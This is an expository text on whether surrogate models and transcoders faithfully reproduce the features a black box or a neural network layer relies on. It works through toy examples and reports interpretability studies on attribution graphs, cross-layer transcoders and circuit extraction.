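Small changes to a feature don't work if the black box consists of decision trees, as the bank's does. Its output is constant except where a feature crosses a threshold, so nearly every derivative is zero. A derivative penalty would then push the surrogate towards using none of the features. The analyst should use larger changes, such as going from one late payment to none.

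Trees and rule lists used as surrogates have the same problem, and the usual algorithms don't train them by gradients. The analyst can still add altered applications, labelled by the black box, to the training data. If she adds a copy of each application with only the phone type changed, a black box that ignores phone type will give both versions the same label, and a split on phone type will lose its advantage. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* suggests fitting surrogates with exact solvers that search for the best tree under constraints. The analyst could require the tree to respond to certain changes as the black box does, although the search may be slow.

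Matching outputs on altered inputs can guarantee similar attributions. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) shows that if the surrogate's output is within $\varepsilon$ of the black box's on every copy of an input with some features masked, each of the surrogate's Shapley values is within $2\varepsilon$ of the black box's. This is because a Shapley value averages differences between two outputs, and each output can be off by at most $\varepsilon$. There are usually far too many copies to query them all, so in practice the analyst trains on a sample. A high R squared on other sampled copies is encouraging, but it doesn't establish the bound, which requires a close match on every copy.

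### Matching the map without the reliance

A student can satisfy an attribution penalty without relying on features the way the teacher does. In *Learning Interpretation with Explainable Knowledge Distillation*, Alharbi, Vu and Thai (2021) trained a separate network to reproduce the teacher's SHAP maps and passed that network's output to the student's classifier. The training doesn't require the classifier to use the regions the maps highlight, so the maps can closely match the teacher's even if the classifier relies on something else.

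The e²KD penalty acts on the student's own attributions, which is safer, but Grad-CAM maps are coarse. In the ImageNet experiments with standard networks, the maps had 7 × 7 cells, each covering 32 × 32 pixels, so two models could use different details within a cell and still have the same map. Cosine similarity also ignores scale, so there is no penalty if every feature affects the student's output a tenth as much as it affects the teacher's.

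If a surrogate's gradients matched the model's everywhere, their outputs could differ only by a constant, but training compares gradients at only a finite number of points. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that a neural network can take any chosen values and gradients at those points, so a flexible surrogate could have no training error and still respond to different features elsewhere. After training, an analyst should test the surrogate on new inputs and change those inputs by more than in training.

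### When a simple surrogate cannot do both

A readable surrogate may be too simple to match both the black box's outputs and the features it uses. The earlier black box, $f=(x_1+x_2)/\sqrt2$, ignores monthly outgoings, $x_3$, even though $x_3$ has a correlation of 0.9 with its output. A linear surrogate limited to one feature predicts best with $x_3$, which gives an R squared of 0.81. With a derivative penalty, the surrogate switches to $x_1$ or $x_2$ once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.27. By that point the penalty has already lowered R squared to 0.77, and the switch lowers it to 0.50. The new surrogate uses a feature that the black box relies on, but it predicts the scores much less accurately and still omits the other feature. A surrogate with two features would avoid this conflict because it could copy $f$ exactly.

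Even flexible networks can have trouble meeting two objectives at once. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) notes that the prediction loss and the explanation loss may favor different changes to the weights, and cites tests in which models trained on both did no better than models trained on labels alone. The explanations in those tests marked objects or misleading regions in images and did not come from a teacher. A teacher's own attributions should conflict less with its outputs, because both describe the same function, but a small student may still have to match one less closely to match the other better.

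Fitting a separate surrogate to each case eases the constraint. On a dataset about cars' fuel consumption, *Interpretable AI with Local Distillation* (2026) reports a squared prediction error of 12.81 for a single sparse linear model and 6.31 for its teacher, a neural network for tabular data. The paper therefore fits a new linear student for each case, with a loss term that pulls the student's prediction towards the teacher's. This term applies only to the prediction, so an analyst who also wants the student to rely on the same features as the teacher would have to add altered copies of the case or a penalty on the coefficients.

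## Surrogates for the internal steps of a neural network

The surrogates described so far imitate a whole black box, from input to final output. Researchers who can see inside a network can instead fit a surrogate to each layer and join the surrogates together. They can then trace which internal steps led to an output, but each surrogate may still reproduce its layer's output through a different computation.

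### Transcoders and replacement models

For each word piece, a language model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Attention layers copy information between word pieces, and layers called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process each word piece separately. An MLP has thousands of neurons, and many respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret.

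A transcoder is a surrogate for an MLP. It receives the same input $x$ and learns to reproduce the MLP's output, usually with many more units than the MLP has neurons but with only a few active at once. A simple version is

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}}x+b),\qquad g(x)=W_{\text{out}}\,z,$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the squared difference between $g(x)$ and the MLP's output, plus a penalty for active units. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, used transcoders to look for circuits, which are small parts of a network that together produce a particular behaviour.

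Researchers call a transcoder's units "features", but these differ from the features in the bank example, which were input columns, such as late payments, that existed before anyone fitted a surrogate. A transcoder's features are directions in the residual stream that it learns during training. For instance, one feature might become active at mentions of Texas and add a fixed list of numbers to the transcoder's output. The original MLP may not use that direction as a unit. Researchers can still test for reliance by changing the direction's contribution inside the original model and checking whether the model's output changes.

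In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced all the MLPs of a small Anthropic language model with a cross-layer transcoder and called the result a replacement model. Each of the transcoder's features reads from one layer and can write to the outputs of that layer's MLP and all later MLPs. The largest version had 10 million features, about 88 of which were active for each word piece.

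The arrows in an attribution graph show how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the model's answer for a given prompt. In the graph for "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one path leads from "plays" and "sport" to features that promote sports in general, and another leads from Jordan's name to features for basketball.

Before drawing the graph, researchers freeze the attention patterns and add back the transcoder's errors on that prompt. The adjusted replacement model then matches the original exactly, whatever features the transcoder learned, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the graph primarily explains the replacement model, and explains the original only if the replacement is faithful.

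### A transcoder that memorises a data point

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) presents a simple case in which a transcoder learns something that the layer it imitates doesn't contain. Olah calls the note "very preliminary" and asks readers to give it no more weight than a few minutes' talk at a lab meeting.

The layer returns the absolute value of each number in its input, using two neurons for each number:

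$$y_i=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

In the ordinary training data, each number is either zero or a random value between −1 and 1, independently of the others. A transcoder trained on these data learns almost exactly the layer's own neurons. Olah then made one particular input, $p=(1,1,1,0,0,\ldots)$, appear in 5% of the data. The transcoder learned an additional feature that contributes

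$$p\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\,p^{\top}x-b)$$

to the output. With $\lambda=1$ and $b=2$, for example, its activation at $p$ is 3 − 2 = 1, so it outputs $p$, which is the correct answer. The features for the first three numbers also shifted so that they were inactive at $p$. The layer has no neuron for $p$, so Olah's "datapoint feature" belongs only to the transcoder.

The datapoint feature lowers the sparsity penalty by reducing the number of features that have to be active at $p$ from three to one. Since $p$ makes up 5% of the data, the average number of active features falls by about 0.1 per input. Olah found that the product of the penalty's strength and the frequency of the repeated point determined whether such features formed.

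The outputs match at $p$, but the Jacobians (the matrices of derivatives) don't. For the first three numbers, with the values above and the ordinary features inactive around $p$, the two Jacobians are

$$J_{\text{layer}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad J_{\text{transcoder}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

If the first number falls from 1 to 0.9, the layer returns (0.9, 1, 1) and the transcoder returns (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). So the transcoder's second output relies on the first number, unlike the layer's. As with prepaid phones, fitting the repeated point can't separate the three numbers, because they always occur together in it.

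Olah added the derivative penalty described in the previous section to the transcoder's training. In the example, the squared difference between the matrices is 6, so the penalty would apply to a transcoder with this datapoint feature despite its perfect output. In Olah's experiment, the datapoint feature disappeared, although the features for the three numbers remained slightly distorted.

However, a transcoder can partly avoid the penalty. A feature with an input weight of 100 and a bias of −99.99 has a slope of 100 but an activation of only 0.01 when its input is 1, so it can correct the derivatives while adding almost nothing to a penalty on the size of activations. Olah reduced this problem with a penalty that comes closer to counting active features.

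A perfect match may not be desirable. Networks seem to represent more concepts than they have neurons by using each neuron for several concepts. If a concept uses ten neurons, Olah expects the layer's Jacobian to have one large component for that concept and nine small ones left over from the neurons' other uses. A readable transcoder should probably leave out the small ones.

### Cross-layer transcoders that skip a step

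Datapoint features arise within a single layer. A cross-layer transcoder can also misrepresent how one layer builds on another, according to *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper. The researchers built a network by hand, so they knew its circuit. Its four inputs are each 1 or −1, and it checks whether $x_1$ differs from $x_2$ and $x_3$ also differs from $x_4$. The first layer computes

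$$\begin{aligned}u_1&=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2-1),&u_2&=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1-1),\\u_3&=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_3-x_4-1),&u_4&=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_4-x_3-1),\end{aligned}$$

and the second combines the results:

$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(u_1+u_2+u_3+u_4-1).$$

With a strong enough sparsity penalty, the cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly on all 16 possible inputs without using any features in the second layer. Its first-layer features worked like a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly. The explanation therefore showed one step from the inputs to the intermediate results and another from the inputs to the answer. A transcoder trained separately for each layer did find the step from the intermediate results to the answer.

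The input (1, −1, 1, −1) shows why the penalty favours the shortcut. In the real network, $u_1$, $u_3$ and $y$ are all active. A cross-layer transcoder can replace them with one feature, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2+x_3-x_4-3)$, which is active only for this input and writes all three values. If someone sets $u_3$ to zero between the layers, the real network's answer changes from 1 to 0, but the transcoder's answer stays at 1 because the feature has already written it.

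The penalty that Ameisen and colleagues use also increases little when a feature writes to extra layers, because it depends on the length of all the feature's output vectors concatenated into one. Nine vectors of length 1 have a concatenated length of 3, whereas nine separate features with one such vector each would have a total length of 9.

A transcoder can easily learn a lookup table for 16 inputs but could not store one for every possible text, so the researchers looked for signs of the same shortcut in real language models. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while separate transcoders had similar numbers throughout. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, nearly all the contributions in the cross-layer graphs came from the first two layers, while those in the graphs from separate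 transcoders came fairly evenly from all layers.

The two kinds of transcoder also led to different explanations of how Gemma completes the MIT licence, a standard software licence, with the word "sell". The cross-layer graph suggested that the model had memorised the text. The other graph included features for lists of present-tense verbs, and these features were also active in unrelated texts. When the researchers suppressed them, the model wrote "selling" instead, and its output changed in a similar way for a licence they had made up.

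The paper calls this evidence preliminary, because nobody knows the true circuits in GPT-2 or Gemma. In Gemma, the two kinds of transcoder also came from different research groups, so differences in training may have contributed. The verb experiment is more convincing, since it changed the output of Gemma itself.

Ameisen and colleagues had already recognised the risk that a cross-layer transcoder could skip steps the original model takes. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer showed a chain of seven steps, all Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder collapsed into its first layer. If Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other over several layers of the original model, the shorter graph does not show this. In one of their examples, the average path from input to answer had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7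 with separate ones. They count short paths as an advantage because such paths are easier to read, but a transcoder that skipped real steps would also produce short paths.

### Tests on the original model

There are good reasons to expect a replacement model to be more faithful than a surrogate that copies only final answers. Olah compares the problem to sorting a list. Many algorithms produce the same sorted list, but two algorithms whose memory matches after every step are probably the same. A transcoder similarly has to reproduce the network's state after each layer, using only one nonlinear step. This limits how much their mechanisms can differ, but the toy models show that some differences remain possible. The datapoint feature fits within one step, and the cross-layer transcoder matched the output of both layers.

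Researchers can also test the graph by changing features inside the original model. Ameisen and colleagues did this while Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, added 36 and 59. The graph had separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. When they suppressed features for numbers ending in 6, the model output 98 instead of 95, as if it had kept the tens digit and taken the last digit from 9 + 9. When they suppressed the features for 9, it output 91, although taking the last digit from 6 + 6 would give 92.

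In another experiment, Anthropic's researchers replaced a Texas feature with a California one, and the model answered "Sacramento". *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that such tests are partly independent of the surrogate, because the original model produces the answer. If the graph were wrong, many of the effects it predicts should not appear.

Some successful predictions tell us little, though. With attention frozen, a direct arrow from one feature to another is almost certain to pass the test, because the effect follows from fixed weights. Checking the predicted indirect effects further downstream is more informative. Ameisen and colleagues also usually changed several features together, often had to push them well below zero, and reported results for the layer where the effect was largest. Their experiments show that the features can influence the answer,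 but only roughly test how much they normally do.

They also made more systematic measurements on the small model:

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Replacement model's most likely next word piece matches the original's | 50% |
| Rank correlation between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of removing it | 0.72 |
| Cosine similarity of the two models' responses, one layer after a change | about 0.8 |
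| Normalised squared error of the response, one layer after a change | about 0.4 |

The 50% agreement is for the replacement model without corrections, on prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence. Agreement would probably be higher on ordinary text, which includes many words that are easy to predict.

The correlation of 0.72 is good evidence that the graphs identify which features affect each other. But it comes from 20 prompts and ignores whether one feature strengthens or suppresses another, so a graph that mixed up the two could still score well. Some of the agreement may also come from direct connections, where the method nearly guarantees it.

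The last two rows come closest to testing feature reliance, because they compare how both models respond to the same change. They are consistent with each other, since two responses of equal size with a cosine of 0.8 have a normalised squared error of 2 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.4. The errors grow considerably over later layers, especially in the size of the response. Larger transcoders predicted the next word piece better, but their responses to changes were slightly less faithful. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that their circuits may be accurate at a very coarse level and leave substantial room for improvement.

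The graphs also leave out what determines where the model attends, and would do so even if every transcoder were perfect. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that the model copied the letter next to the correct date, but not how it identified that date.

### Later checks

*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) trained sparse additions to a base model so that it would imitate a reasoning model with seven billion parameters. The adapted model chose the same next word piece as the reasoning model in up to 90.8% of cases, compared with 60.8% for the base model alone. The researchers then swapped some of the adapted model's layers into the reasoning model. When they trained without a term called the bridging loss, the internal states still matched closely but the outputs of these mixed models diverged much more, so matching the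 states was not enough to make the layers interchangeable.

*DifFRACT* (2026) replaced 32 MLPs in the image generator FLUX.1 schnell with transcoders. Over 512 prompts, the modified model's images were qualitatively the same as the original's, though not identical. This is encouraging, but the comparison measures only prediction fidelity.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, tested the mechanism more directly by measuring the cosine between the Jacobians of the MLP and the transcoder. This score would be 0.58 for the two matrices in the absolute-value example. In one late layer of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder scored about 0.3. Nearly all of that came from features that closely copied single MLP neurons. The remaining features together scored only about 0.05.

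Those other features also depended more on chance. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a transcoder with about a million features twice, from different random starting points, and only about 22,000 features had a close match in the other version. Nearly half of the matched features were copies of neurons. A graph full of unmatched features may therefore be a product of one training run, like the unstable surrogate trees described earlier.

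They also kept only the most active neurons of each MLP and added a learned linear correction. This approximation reproduced the MLPs' outputs less accurately than transcoders did but preserved the model's final predictions better. Some of what a transcoder reproduces may therefore have little effect on the model's behaviour.

Despite these results, many of the other features can still describe what a layer's output contains, even if they misrepresent how the layer computed it, because they recognise particular pairs of words that no single neuron detects. A score of 0.3 is also hard to judge, since Olah's argument implies that a good transcoder shouldn't reach 1. Derivatives capture only the effects of small changes, and Shabalin and Piotrowski did not measure faithfulness under larger interventions.

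They also looked briefly at two cross-layer transcoders. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron. They treat this as preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful.

### Different circuits with the same mechanism

Two transcoders can give different graphs without either showing the wrong mechanism. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) show why in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, which studies circuits made of a network's own connections between attention heads and MLPs. Their algorithm removes a connection if replacing its signal with one from a corrupted prompt barely changes the output.

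Suppose either of two connections can carry the information the model needs. The algorithm can remove whichever one it tests first, after which the other becomes essential. A slightly different set of prompts could reverse the choice, even though the network hasn't changed. Leave-one-out ablation had a similar problem with the applicant who had both a late payment and a court judgment.

Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five language models, the largest with 1.4 billion parameters. The models' task was to continue a repeated sequence, for example by producing D after "A B C D … A B C". The words came from one of four frequency bands, ranging from rare to common, or from a mixture of all four. Circuits from different bands differed more than circuits extracted repeatedly from the same band, which could suggest that the models process rare and common words differently.

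Their tests of what the circuits do found no reliable evidence of this:

- Connections that appeared in the circuits for only one type of prompt improved accuracy on the other types by 81% to 97% as much as on their own.
- In the four larger models, the connections shared by at least three of the five types of prompt were enough for nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy.
- When the researchers swapped internal activations between frequency bands in those models, the output followed the swapped-in activations at least 94% of the time.

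Even three circuits extracted from the same band could look very different. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of connections appeared in all three, yet each circuit worked about as well on the others' test prompts. The tests can also detect real differences. In small networks trained to follow two rules that used different components, the same procedure found both the different circuits and their different functions.

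A circuit can also score well partly because of connections that aren't in it. When scoring a circuit, many studies keep all the outgoing connections of every selected component, including those the algorithm rejected. For the connections common to all five types of prompt, keeping the rejected connections raised accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points.

These findings suggest that the number of arrows two attribution graphs share is not a reliable measure of faithfulness. But some differences between graphs may still matter. The circuits in the study consist of actual connections in the network, whereas a transcoder's features may correspond to nothing in the network. Makou and colleagues leave open whether circuits made of such features are interchangeable in the same way.

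The two accounts in the Boolean example can't both be right, because they predict different answers when someone changes an intermediate result. The same kind of test could help with the MIT licence. Suppressing the verb features changed Gemma's answer, so an account based only on memorisation is incomplete. Memorisation may still play a part, and the graph from the separate transcoders also contained direct connections from words specific to the licence.
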